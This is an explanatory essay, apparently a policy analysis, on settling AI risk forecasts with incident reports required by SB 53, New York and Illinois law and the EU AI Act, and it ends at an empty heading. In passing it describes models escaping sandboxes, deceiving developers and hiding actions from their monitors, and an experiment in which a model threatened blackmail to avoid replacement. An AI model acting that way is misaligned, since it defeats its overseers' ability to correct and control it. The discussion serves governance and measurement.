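# Using mandatory AI incident reports to settle scored risk forecasts

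## What a scored forecast needs and what an incident report provides

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely its author thinks some event is. A company might put a 20% chance on one of its models escaping a test environment within the next year. Other people can score that forecast only if somebody establishes whether the event happened. Forecasters call this decision *resolution*, and the person or body that makes it is the *resolver*. The *resolution rules*, fixed in advance, set out which evidence decides the outcome, by what date, and who judges. The evidence is easy to find for elections and football matches, but often not for accidents inside AI companies, since the company may be the only party that knows about them.

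California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain serious incidents to the state. Comparable laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act also requires incident reports. If the reports are good enough, a resolver could use them to settle forecasts about AI risk.

### Why forecasters turn to lesser events

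The most important forecasts concern catastrophic risk, which in the state laws means, roughly, the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. *California SB 53* (2025), as archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI legislation, requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their assessments of this risk when they release a new frontier model. Normally every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risk from using their models internally. Neither summary has to include a probability. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found that SB 53 and the AI Act leave the method of assessment largely undefined, and that experts have no consensus on the best method.

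Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year at 1%, and a critic puts it at 10%. The developer then gives a year without a catastrophe a probability of 0.99, and the critic gives it 0.90. If no catastrophe happens, the outcome favours the developer by a factor of only 1.1, which is very weak evidence. A catastrophe would favour the critic by a factor of 10.

Nuclear engineers faced a version of this problem in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which broke a reactor catastrophe down into smaller failures that engineers could observe, gave each a probability, and combined them into an estimate for the whole. Jackson and colleagues draw on the study but doubt that its method fully carries over to general-purpose AI models, because it assumes that engineers can list the ways a system will fail, and these models work in settings too open-ended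 for that. Their objection doesn't rule out tracking smaller failures, though, and the same paper describes statistical models that revise a risk estimate as incidents come in.

A *precursor event* is a smaller failure, like a model escaping its test environment, that people take as a sign of catastrophic risk. The most detailed proposal for scoring forecasts of such events is the economist Abaluck's *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026). He would have an outside agency run AI forecasting systems with read-only access to every leading laboratory's code and research notes. The systems would estimate the probability of disasters over the next one to twelve months, and a high enough estimate would trigger regulation, up to a pause in development. Because the disasters are too rare to test anyone's accuracy, Abaluck adds "validation" events that resolve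 more often, including security incidents short of disaster and signs that a model can replicate itself. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts and practised forecasters similarly gave probabilities for both an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity and a much smaller AI harm event.

The weak point is inferring skill at forecasting catastrophes from skill at forecasting precursors. Someone with a good record of forecasting escapes from test environments knows something about how often models escape. But whether an escape leads to mass harm also depends on things that record doesn't measure, such as what the model does next and how fast people respond. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. It cites a forecasting contest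 that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, in which tracking people's accuracy identified forecasters who did much better than the baselines. The paper calls extending these methods to long-horizon questions an open problem. Precursor scores therefore seem more useful for ruling forecasters out than for certifying them. A developer that does badly on precursors gives little reason to trust its forecasts of catastrophes, but doing well on them, the only test available, doesn't show that those forecasts are reliable.

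### How the score works

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it doesn't. A forecaster's score over many questions is the mean of the individual scores, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) sets out.

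The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*: a forecaster expects the best score by stating their true probability. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark for AI forecasters, give a short proof. If the event's true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score works out as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. Suppose a developer privately believes the chance of an escape is 20%. Its expected score is 0.16 if it states 20%, 0.1825 if it states 5% to reassure the public, and 0.20 if it states 0%. Misstating its belief therefore worsens its expected score, though it may get lucky on any single question. Simple accuracy, the share of forecasts that fall on the right side of 50%, gives no such incentive to state the true belief, since 5% and 45% count the same.

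The penalty gets very small for rare events, which matters for the choice of precursors. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 100 questions, half of them coin-flips and half about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin-flips averages about 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good on the coin-flips averages about 0.1 and appears to be better. So if a scorer mixes the one rare question people care about with easier ones, a developer could be badly wrong on it and still get a good average.

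Scoring also requires many resolved predictions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a scorer needs about 350 to reliably detect that a forecaster beats market prices by 0.02 on the Brier scale, and roughly four times as many to detect an edge of 0.01. Their figures assume questions from a prediction market, so they give only an order of magnitude for AI incidents. Even so, if a precursor occurs once or twice a year across the industry, a scorer would need a very long time to tell a good forecaster from a mediocre one.

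### What the resolver needs

A scoring rule takes the outcome, 1 or 0, as an input. Somebody has to determine that outcome, and the data they use must meet five requirements.

Forecasters need a fixed definition of the event before they forecast. Abaluck asks for the precision of a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi, two prediction markets, and lists what each forecast must specify. His example is an AI-assisted biological incident with at least a million deaths, anywhere in the world, by 1 June 2029. The forecast applies only if OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards, and the incident counts only if access to that model was a substantial contributing factor. This last condition looks the hardest to settle, because somebody would have to judge how the attackers would have fared without the model. Wording matters too, and *Artificial General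 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites survey evidence that rephrasing a question about advanced AI can move the median answer by decades.

The record also has to be complete, or at least incomplete to a known degree. Most questions of this kind resolve "no" by default, because the resolver finds no evidence of the event and concludes that it did not happen. The less likely a real event is to leave a trace, the weaker that inference is. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, draws on press reports, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* says it probably undercounts for that reason. Even mature systems miss events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that US aviation's reporting systems, of which there are more than ten,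 capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Wrong resolutions also weaken the guarantee that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their honest probabilities, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out.

A question also needs two dates, one by which the event must happen and one on which the resolver settles the question. *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, separated them. The drug company Roche had asked how many AI incidents and hazards in healthcare the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, would count from February to May 2026. Forecasting was to stop on 29 May, and the question would be settled once the OECD had its figures for the month.

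Someone independent has to judge whether a forecast came true. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had their benchmark read outcomes automatically from the system that Polymarket itself uses, so that no curator of the benchmark could alter them. This suits questions whose answers already exist as a yes or a no. AI incidents are reported as narratives, so a person has to decide whether each narrative fits the forecast's definition, and that person should not work for the forecaster.

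Finally, the resolver must be able to see the evidence. Public access is simplest because anyone can then check the answer. Alternatively, a trusted reader could see confidential material and announce only the result. Abaluck's scheme handles the forecasts in a similar way. Its AI evaluators read proprietary code in a sealed environment and release only probabilities, plus a sealed explanation for the regulator. An official could settle questions the same way, but outsiders would have to take the official's word.

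### What mandatory reporting offers, and what it is for

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Mandatory reporting looks attractive to someone settling a forecast because it puts the duty to report on the party that knows about the incident. In California, a developer must report a "critical safety incident", a term the statute defines, to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report faces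 a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The reporting form also suits the purpose because it must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Press-based databases have no comparable requirements.

A definition in a statute can still be unsettled in practice. In comments on another proposed framework that relies on the phrase "critical safety incident", the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, pointed to the 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the country still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if definitions are vague, each company will interpret the criteria its own way and the reports will not be comparable. A resolver could then have to record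 the same event as a 1 at one company and a 0 at another.

Legislators created incident reporting for purposes other than scoring forecasts. In SB 53's opening findings, they describe it as a way to monitor the effects of AI after release and to inform the authorities promptly of emerging risks, and they say the law as a whole aims to alert policymakers and the public to serious harms. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers the AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as recruitment or medical software, and lists the duty's aims as early warning, accountability, quick corrective action and public trust. A separate duty covers the most capable general-purpose models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, it exists to inform the assessment of systemic risk and narrow the information gap between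 companies and government.

Many forecasting questions rest on official data collected for another purpose, so incident reports can still be usable, but the difference in purpose causes some problems. An early-warning system can tolerate false alarms much better than missed events, whereas either one gives a resolver a wrong answer. Regulators also value speed more than finality. California lets developers amend a report after filing it, and the Commission's draft tells providers to send an incomplete first report if necessary to meet the deadline, so a resolver has to know which version counts. Confidentiality helps regulators too. California's legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records law on the ground that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

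The larger difficulty is that the events most useful for scoring may fall below the legal threshold for reporting. The Institute for Law & AI notes that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the state laws require actual harm, although governments would presumably want the information before mass harm occurs. The Frontier Model Forum thinks precursor events and near misses generally belong in voluntary channels, because broad mandatory triggers could overwhelm regulators with reports and discourage companies from sharing early signs. Its members are the companies that would have to file, so its view calls for some caution. Wei and Heim independently support part of that view. They say systems meant both to teach safety lessons and to hold companies accountable are rare, because fear of fines deters people from volunteering what went wrong. They list one use of incident data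 that comes close to scoring forecasts, which is estimating risks for insurance policies.

### Whether anyone already does this

No question on the public forecasting platforms Metaculus, Manifold or Good Judgment Open appears to resolve on reports made under the state laws or the AI Act, though Kalshi or Polymarket, where listings change quickly, may have one. No published scheme for scoring AI risk forecasts appears to use these reports either. Abaluck's proposal comes closest, but his list of what each forecast must specify in advance omits the record that settles it and the person who reads that record.

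Existing questions work around the gap. The OECD count in the Roche question comes from a monitor that, according to Wei and Heim, searches the web for media reports, so it has the weaknesses of press coverage. A Manifold market, reproduced on the site Mantic, asks whether an AI system will escape control in 2026 and cause at least $100 million in damage. It accepts regulatory filings as evidence, alongside incident databases, court documents and news reports, but the incident must be publicly documented by 31 December 2026. California's list of reports that agencies owe the Legislature (*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*) gives the due date of Cal OES's first summary of critical safety incidents as 1 January 2027, one day after the market's deadline.

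Other forecasting questions are about reporting itself. In Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025), forecasters estimated the chance that a judge would block any part of SB 53. On Metaculus, 31 forecasters gave a 33% chance that the US government will maintain a list of AI safety incidents by 2030.

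## Matching the forecast to US state reporting duties

An incident report can settle a forecast only if the law requires the developer to report that kind of event. Otherwise, the developer may not report the event even if it happened, so the resolver learns nothing from the lack of a report. So the resolver first has to compare the forecast's wording with the law's.

Matching a forecast to the American state laws mostly means learning one definition, because California, New York and Illinois all require reports of "critical safety incidents". The definitions in the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have nearly identical wording. Each has the same four categories, and an incident qualifies if it meets every element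 of at least one.

### Who has to report

The reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, meaning a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning. Developers have to report only incidents involving their own frontier models, so if a model below that threshold injures someone, its developer has no duty to report, though California and Illinois encourage reporting.

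All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones, which together with their affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, risk a penalty for failing to. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the bill that gave New York's law its present form, keeps California's cap of $1 million for a first violation but allows up to $3 million for later ones. The text that the first chamber of the Illinois General Assembly passed has the same two caps. Because a smaller developer faces no penalty under these laws, the absence of a report from one deserves less weight than the absence of a report from a large developer.

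### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Two of the four categories depend on the term "catastrophic risk", whose legal meaning is a good deal narrower than its everyday one. All of the following have to hold:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
- More than 50 people would die or suffer serious injury, or the property damage and losses would exceed $1 billion.
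- The harm would come from a single incident.
- In that incident the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or it evades the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

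The term excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software when the model didn't materially contribute to that harm. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count as a loss of property.

These conditions exclude some events that most people would call catastrophic. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage, the gang probably supplies the "meaningful human oversight" that puts the attack outside the definition. The dollar figure is also hard to apply, because published estimates of a cyberattack's cost often include lost sales, ransom payments and cleanup. The state laws count damage to tangible and intangible property, but their definitions don't settle whether any of those items qualifies.

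The single-incident condition matters most for forecasts about totals. Six attacks that cost $200 million each add up to $1.2 billion, yet none crosses the threshold by itself. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran ten AI incidents through an escalation procedure of their own design and compared it with existing laws. They point out that SB 53 does not provide for adding up related incidents, whereas the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance require firms to combine incidents that share a root cause. They raise a similar objection about harms that build up with no clear starting point, such as psychological harm to chatbot users. A forecast about the yearly total of such harm has no counterpart in the state laws, however large the total.

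### Weight theft that injures someone

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The weight-theft category applies only when someone accesses, modifies or exfiltrates (copies out) a frontier model's weights without authorisation and this results in death or bodily injury to at least one person.

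Gomez and colleagues give the harm element of this category as "death, bodily injury, or property damage," citing section 1107, which is in a different part of the same act. SB 53 added one chapter to California's Business and Professions Code and another to its Labor Code, and each chapter has its own definition of a critical safety incident. In the Labor Code definition, at section 1107, the weight-theft category extends to damage to, or loss of, property. That definition also covers foundation models in general, while the one in the Business and Professions Code covers only frontier models.

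The Labor Code definition applies only to its own chapter, which protects whistleblowers. It identifies the employees whom the chapter covers, who are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The duty to report is in section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, and the definition for that duty, in section 22757.11, requires "death or bodily injury". New York and Illinois use the same wording, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes it correctly. So if thieves steal a model's weights and use them for a $50 million fraud that kills or injures nobody, a Californian developer has no duty under this category to report the theft. A resolver who copied the harm element from Gomez and colleagues would expect a report and, finding none, might wrongly record that no theft took place.

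The narrow wording looks deliberate. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, lists the amendments legislators made to address opponents' concerns. One of them limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The committee doesn't name the categories, but they are probably the two that now require death or bodily injury.

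Even when a theft leads to an injury, the developer may never find out, because the thief runs the copied model on other machines. Gomez and colleagues note that a developer can see weights leave its systems without seeing the harm that follows. The definition also sets no time limit between theft and injury, so a theft in 2027 could become reportable in 2029, long after a resolver had closed the question.

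### Harm from a realised catastrophic risk

This category covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Every condition in the definition of catastrophic risk must be met, and the harm must have happened.

The wording could be read to cover harm below the thresholds. If an autonomous attack on a water plant could have killed hundreds of people but injured three, someone could argue that a catastrophic risk partly materialised and that the injuries resulted from it. The more natural reading is that the risk materialises only when the harm crosses the thresholds, because the risk in question is a risk of harm above them. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, seem to read it that way, since they treat the 50-person and $1 billion figures as the harm this category requires.

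They also argue that if only mass casualties and massive damage trigger a report, the report adds little to what the government and the public already know. Resolvers would also learn little, since they would hear that an AI system had killed 60 people without a confidential filing, though the filing might help show what part the model played.

### Loss of control that injures someone

The elements here are a frontier model, a loss of control over it, and a resulting death or bodily injury. None of the three laws defines loss of control or specifies whether the developer or the user has to lose it. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions both the developer and the user, but it uses a different phrase, "evading the control", so a resolver can rely on it only with caution.

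For most forecasts, the injury element settles the question without any need to argue about control. If a developer loses control of a model and it destroys $900 million worth of data without hurting anybody, the incident fails this category because nobody was injured, and it fails the catastrophic-risk category because the damage is below $1 billion. Property damage of up to $1 billion never triggers the duty by itself.

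### Deception of the developer

The remaining category requires no harm at all. Gomez and colleagues single it out as the only part of SB 53's definition that works as a trigger before anyone has confirmed harm, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* likewise treats the clause as deciding whether such an event is reportable. Nearly every forecast about a precursor event therefore depends on it. It has five elements:

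1. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques.
2. It uses them against its frontier developer.
3. It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
4. This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.
5. The manner in which it happens "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The laws don't define deceptive techniques. Arnold and Llerena call deception notoriously hard to define, especially if it depends on an AI agent's intentions. A model that openly breaks through a barrier may be using every means available to finish its task. Evidence that it disguised its commands or gave a false account afterwards would make the case for deception much stronger.

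The deception also has to target the developer. If a bank runs an agent built on a frontier model and the agent fools the bank's own monitoring software, this requirement probably isn't met, because the bank is a customer. If more businesses run agents under their own supervision, more deception of this kind will fall outside the reporting duty.

The exception for evaluations is narrow. The committee's analysis describes an experiment in which researchers told a Claude model that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. The exception is meant for scenarios staged to bring out such behaviour. But if a model deceives its developer during a test of, say, its hacking ability, the exception arguably doesn't apply, because the test was not designed to elicit deception. Arnold and Llerena reason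 in the same way.

They consider the risk element the hardest to satisfy, and it is also the most awkward for forecasting. The laws give no baseline, so it isn't clear whether the risk must have increased compared with the developer's last assessment, the previous model or something else. The bigger problem is that people forecast precursor events because they can't measure catastrophic risk directly, but someone has to judge that risk to know whether a precursor is reportable. Arnold and Llerena similarly object that the laws require developers to have this information before they file, when incident reports should produce it.

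New York's legislators first passed a broader definition of a reportable incident. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the earlier text covered theft or escape of a model's weights, autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, critical failures of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use. None had to injure anyone, but each had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* gives the threshold for critical harm as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopted California's definition instead. The earlier definition would have suited forecasters better because it covered theft and escape directly, though somebody would still have had to judge whether the risk had increased.

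### Who decides, and what the report contains

The developer first decides whether an incident qualifies, because it must file the report and give its reasons. The agency must then review the report, but the reporting sections don't require it to announce whether it agrees, so a resolver can't count on an official ruling. If a large developer doesn't report an incident that the attorney general thinks it should have, the attorney general can sue, and a court would then have to interpret the definition.

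New York may get clearer rules without a lawsuit. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that the law gives rulemaking powers to the new office that will run the scheme. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to SB 53's definitions of who counts as a developer and which models count as frontier models, but this duty doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

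Members of the public can also report incidents in all three states, so victims, researchers and employees can report what a company leaves out. In California, they use the same portal as developers, and both can file confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A public filing alone is weak evidence that a qualifying incident happened, because outsiders will rarely know whether a model deceived its developer and the agencies don't have to review public reports.

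The reporting forms in California, New York and Illinois cover the same four items: the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a description and any link to internal use. The laws don't require the developer to name the model, count the injured or estimate the cost. The reasons are probably the most useful part for a resolver, since a developer can hardly explain why an incident qualifies without indicating which category it falls under. A forecast that depends on a figure, such as damage above $200 million, needs another source for it.

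### Where the three laws differ

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized". That is fair for the definition, but the related duties differ in several ways that affect what a resolver can infer.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
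| Report goes to | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Duty begins when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that it occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| Location limit | None stated | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | None stated for incident reports |
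| Exempt bodies | None named | Accredited New York universities doing academic AI research, and the Empire AI consortium | None named |
| Federal report can replace the state report | Yes, under a federal rule that Cal OES designates | Yes, but the developer must send the state a copy | Yes, if the federal rule also requires independent audits |

When the duty to report begins probably matters most. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026) and the Illinois act both require a developer to report once it reasonably believes an incident has occurred. In California the developer has to discover a critical safety incident, and it could argue that it hasn't discovered one until it is satisfied that every element holds. The deception category involves a judgement about catastrophic risk, so a developer may never be satisfied that an incident qualifies. New York and Illinois will therefore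 probably get more reports of doubtful cases, and more that turn out to be mistaken. All three states let developers amend their reports.

If Cal OES or the Illinois agency designates an equivalent federal rule, a developer can comply by reporting under that rule, and the state may never receive the report. New York avoids this by requiring a copy of the report.

One event can produce reports in three states, so a resolver who adds up the states' counts could record it three times. The duplicates would be hard to spot because the states will publish only anonymised totals.

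### Four forecasts against the definition

The table applies the definition to four events that people might want to forecast. In each, a frontier developer's own model is involved and nobody is hurt.

| Forecast event | Is the duty triggered? | Deciding element |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a model's weights | Not triggered | Death or bodily injury |
| A model escapes its sandbox (an isolated test environment) | Arguable | Deceptive techniques, then materially increased catastrophic risk |
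| A model carries out a cyberattack that costs $200 million | Not triggered | Damage above $1 billion |
| A model hides its actions from the developer's monitor | Arguable | Materially increased catastrophic risk |

None of the four clearly triggers the duty. The theft and the cyberattack could still be reportable under the deception category if the model also deceived its developer, for example by helping to smuggle out its own weights. A sandbox escape would not be reportable if the model got out through a software flaw without concealing anything, because the deception element would be missing.

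For the two arguable events, a report under the deception category is fairly good evidence that the event happened, because the developer has accepted that all five elements hold, or at least that it has reason to believe they do. But the lack of a report is poor evidence that the event didn't happen, because the developer may have seen it and concluded that the risk had not materially increased.

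A forecaster can match the law more closely by writing the missing elements into the question, for instance by asking whether a theft of weights will lead to an injury. That event is much rarer than theft alone, so it is less useful for scoring. The forecaster could instead ask whether any developer will file a report under the deception category. That question fits the law exactly, but the forecaster then has to predict a company's legal judgement as well as the behaviour of its models.

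## Matching the forecast to EU reporting duties

The EU's AI Act has one definition of a reportable event, the "serious incident" in Article 3(49), and two duties to report it. Article 73 applies to companies that supply AI systems for sensitive uses, and Article 55 to those that supply the most capable general-purpose models. A resolver needs to know which duty covers the forecast event, because the reports can go to different authorities and, for now, Article 73 applies to almost nobody.

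### Who has to report, and to whom

Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools for recruitment or credit scoring. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) describes a provider as a company that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. The provider must report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority, a regulator that polices product safety. If it doesn't, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

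Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable models. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, quotes the requirement that they "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" the relevant information about serious incidents. They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. This duty has applied since August 2025, and nearly all forecasts about escapes, stolen weights and deceptive models depend on it.

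The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. The AI Office may therefore receive reports from companies that the state laws don't cover.

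### The four kinds of harm

An event is a serious incident if an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" leads directly or indirectly to at least one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
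- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition covers only harm that has already occurred, so it has no counterpart to the deception category in the state laws. But the harm can be far smaller than a catastrophe. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms undefined or vague. The Commission published draft guidance in September 2025 to clarify them, but only for high-risk systems under Article 73.

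A serious injury to one person is enough to meet the health category, and act legal's summary of the rules for models includes mental as well as physical harm. Psychological harm to a chatbot user, which the state laws don't clearly cover, could therefore be reportable in the EU.

The infrastructure category covers only disruptions that are both serious and irreversible. If an AI system's error cuts off a city's electricity for six hours and engineers then restore it, the provider could argue that the disruption was reversible. The same power cut would still be reportable if a hospital patient died because of it.

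The state laws have nothing like the EU's fundamental-rights category. The draft guidance limits this category to infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The guidance's examples include credit scoring that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods and biometric identification that often misidentifies people of certain backgrounds. A forecast that a hiring tool will unlawfully reject at least one applicant could fit the category's literal wording, but under the guidance such an event would usually be too small to report.

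The property category has no minimum amount, whereas the state laws require more than $1 billion in damage. It can therefore cover many more events, but the text doesn't make clear whether a loss of $2 million, for example, is "serious". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also finds the law not entirely clear on how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

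### Indirect causes and mere suspicion

The words "directly or indirectly" set a loose standard of causation, and the Commission considers an indirect link enough. If an AI system misreads a medical scan, a doctor relies on the result, and the patient is harmed, the provider has to report it, even though the doctor made the final decision. The draft guidance treats a loan refusal based on a flawed AI assessment the same way.

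Model providers that follow the EU's code must report harm even before they have established that their model caused it. According to act legal, a reasonable suspicion is enough. That makes a first report weaker evidence for a resolver. A developer might report a user's death because the user had spoken to its chatbot for weeks, then find after investigating that the chatbot played no part. A report also wouldn't settle a question like Abaluck's, which requires access to the model to be a substantial contributing factor, because the reporting standard is much lower.

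It is less clear whether deliberate misuse counts. A model that a criminal uses to write malicious software may be working as designed. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes a reportable event as a malfunction that leads to one of the four outcomes, which seems to exclude this case. But the Act's wording is "incident or malfunctioning", and "incident" presumably covers something that "malfunctioning" doesn't. The draft guidance doesn't clearly help, since the examples in Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* are misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour, none of which describes misuse. The case for including misuse is stronger for general-purpose models, because the report must describe any circumvention of the developer's safeguards, and that requirement would make little sense if misuse never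 counted.

The draft guidance is an unreliable basis for resolution rules. The consultation closed on 7 November 2025, and Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. When the European Commission proposed further amendments to the Act that same month, it listed the guidance as still under preparation. It is unclear whether a final version has replaced the draft, so anyone who relies on one of these readings should copy it into the resolution rules instead of referring to "the Commission's guidance". The draft also doesn't address Article 55, although Latham & Watkins suggest that companies with both duties use it as a reference point. For models, the closest equivalents are the code and a reporting template that the Commission published separately.

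### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply with the Act. Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter, which covers serious incidents, matters to forecasters because it adds a trigger to the four kinds of harm in Article 3(49). The added trigger is a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights and has its own reporting deadline.

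The code's glossary (European Commission, 2025) defines exfiltration as any access to a model's weights or associated assets in secure storage, or their transfer out of it, by an unauthorised person or the model itself. Neither the glossary nor act legal's summary of the trigger mentions injury.

A company could argue for a narrower reading of Commitment 9, in which the Act's definition of "serious incident" still applies. A breach would then count only if it led to one of the four harms, and the code would merely set a shorter deadline for reporting such breaches. The broader reading seems more natural, because there would be little point in naming weight exfiltration if it never counted by itself. But no court appears to have ruled on this, and a resolver should expect some companies to prefer the narrow reading.

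The glossary defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Act legal's summary gives no separate deadline for reporting near misses. They appear only as supporting information, when a provider reports a serious incident and has noticed a pattern of near misses that may be connected to it, so a forecaster who wants to count near misses will find few of them in these reports.

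#### Companies that did not sign

The code doesn't bind companies that haven't signed it. They still have the duty in Article 55, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they must demonstrate compliance by other means. These need not include the code's list of triggers. A non-signatory whose weights were stolen could reasonably argue that none of the four harms occurred and it had nothing to report.

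The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since made it harder to extend the code to everyone by removing the European Commission's power to approve such codes through a binding act. According to its recitals, the codes have limited legal effect, and following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance. So before inferring anything from a missing report, a resolver should check the Commission's public list of signatories to see whether the company had signed the safety chapter.

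Signing doesn't guarantee that a company has a working procedure either. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, looked for serious-incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found no information on any. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster reporting, according to Euractiv.

#### What a report contains

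The EU reports should be much more useful to a resolver than the state ones, if the resolver can see them, since the AI Office has to treat them as confidential under Article 78. The state forms need not even name the model. Under Commitment 9, the first report must already give:

- the start and end dates, or the best estimates of them;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved, and the evidence of its involvement;
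- the company's response, and what it recommends that the authorities do.

The company has to record what it doesn't yet know. It then sends regular updates, and a final report adds an analysis of the root cause. The final report is the one to use for questions about causation. Act legal implies that the Commission's template has no clear field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, so a resolver may have to work this out from the contents.

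Companies may also group similar incidents in one report, so a forecast of how many incidents will happen has to specify whether the resolver counts incidents or reports.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

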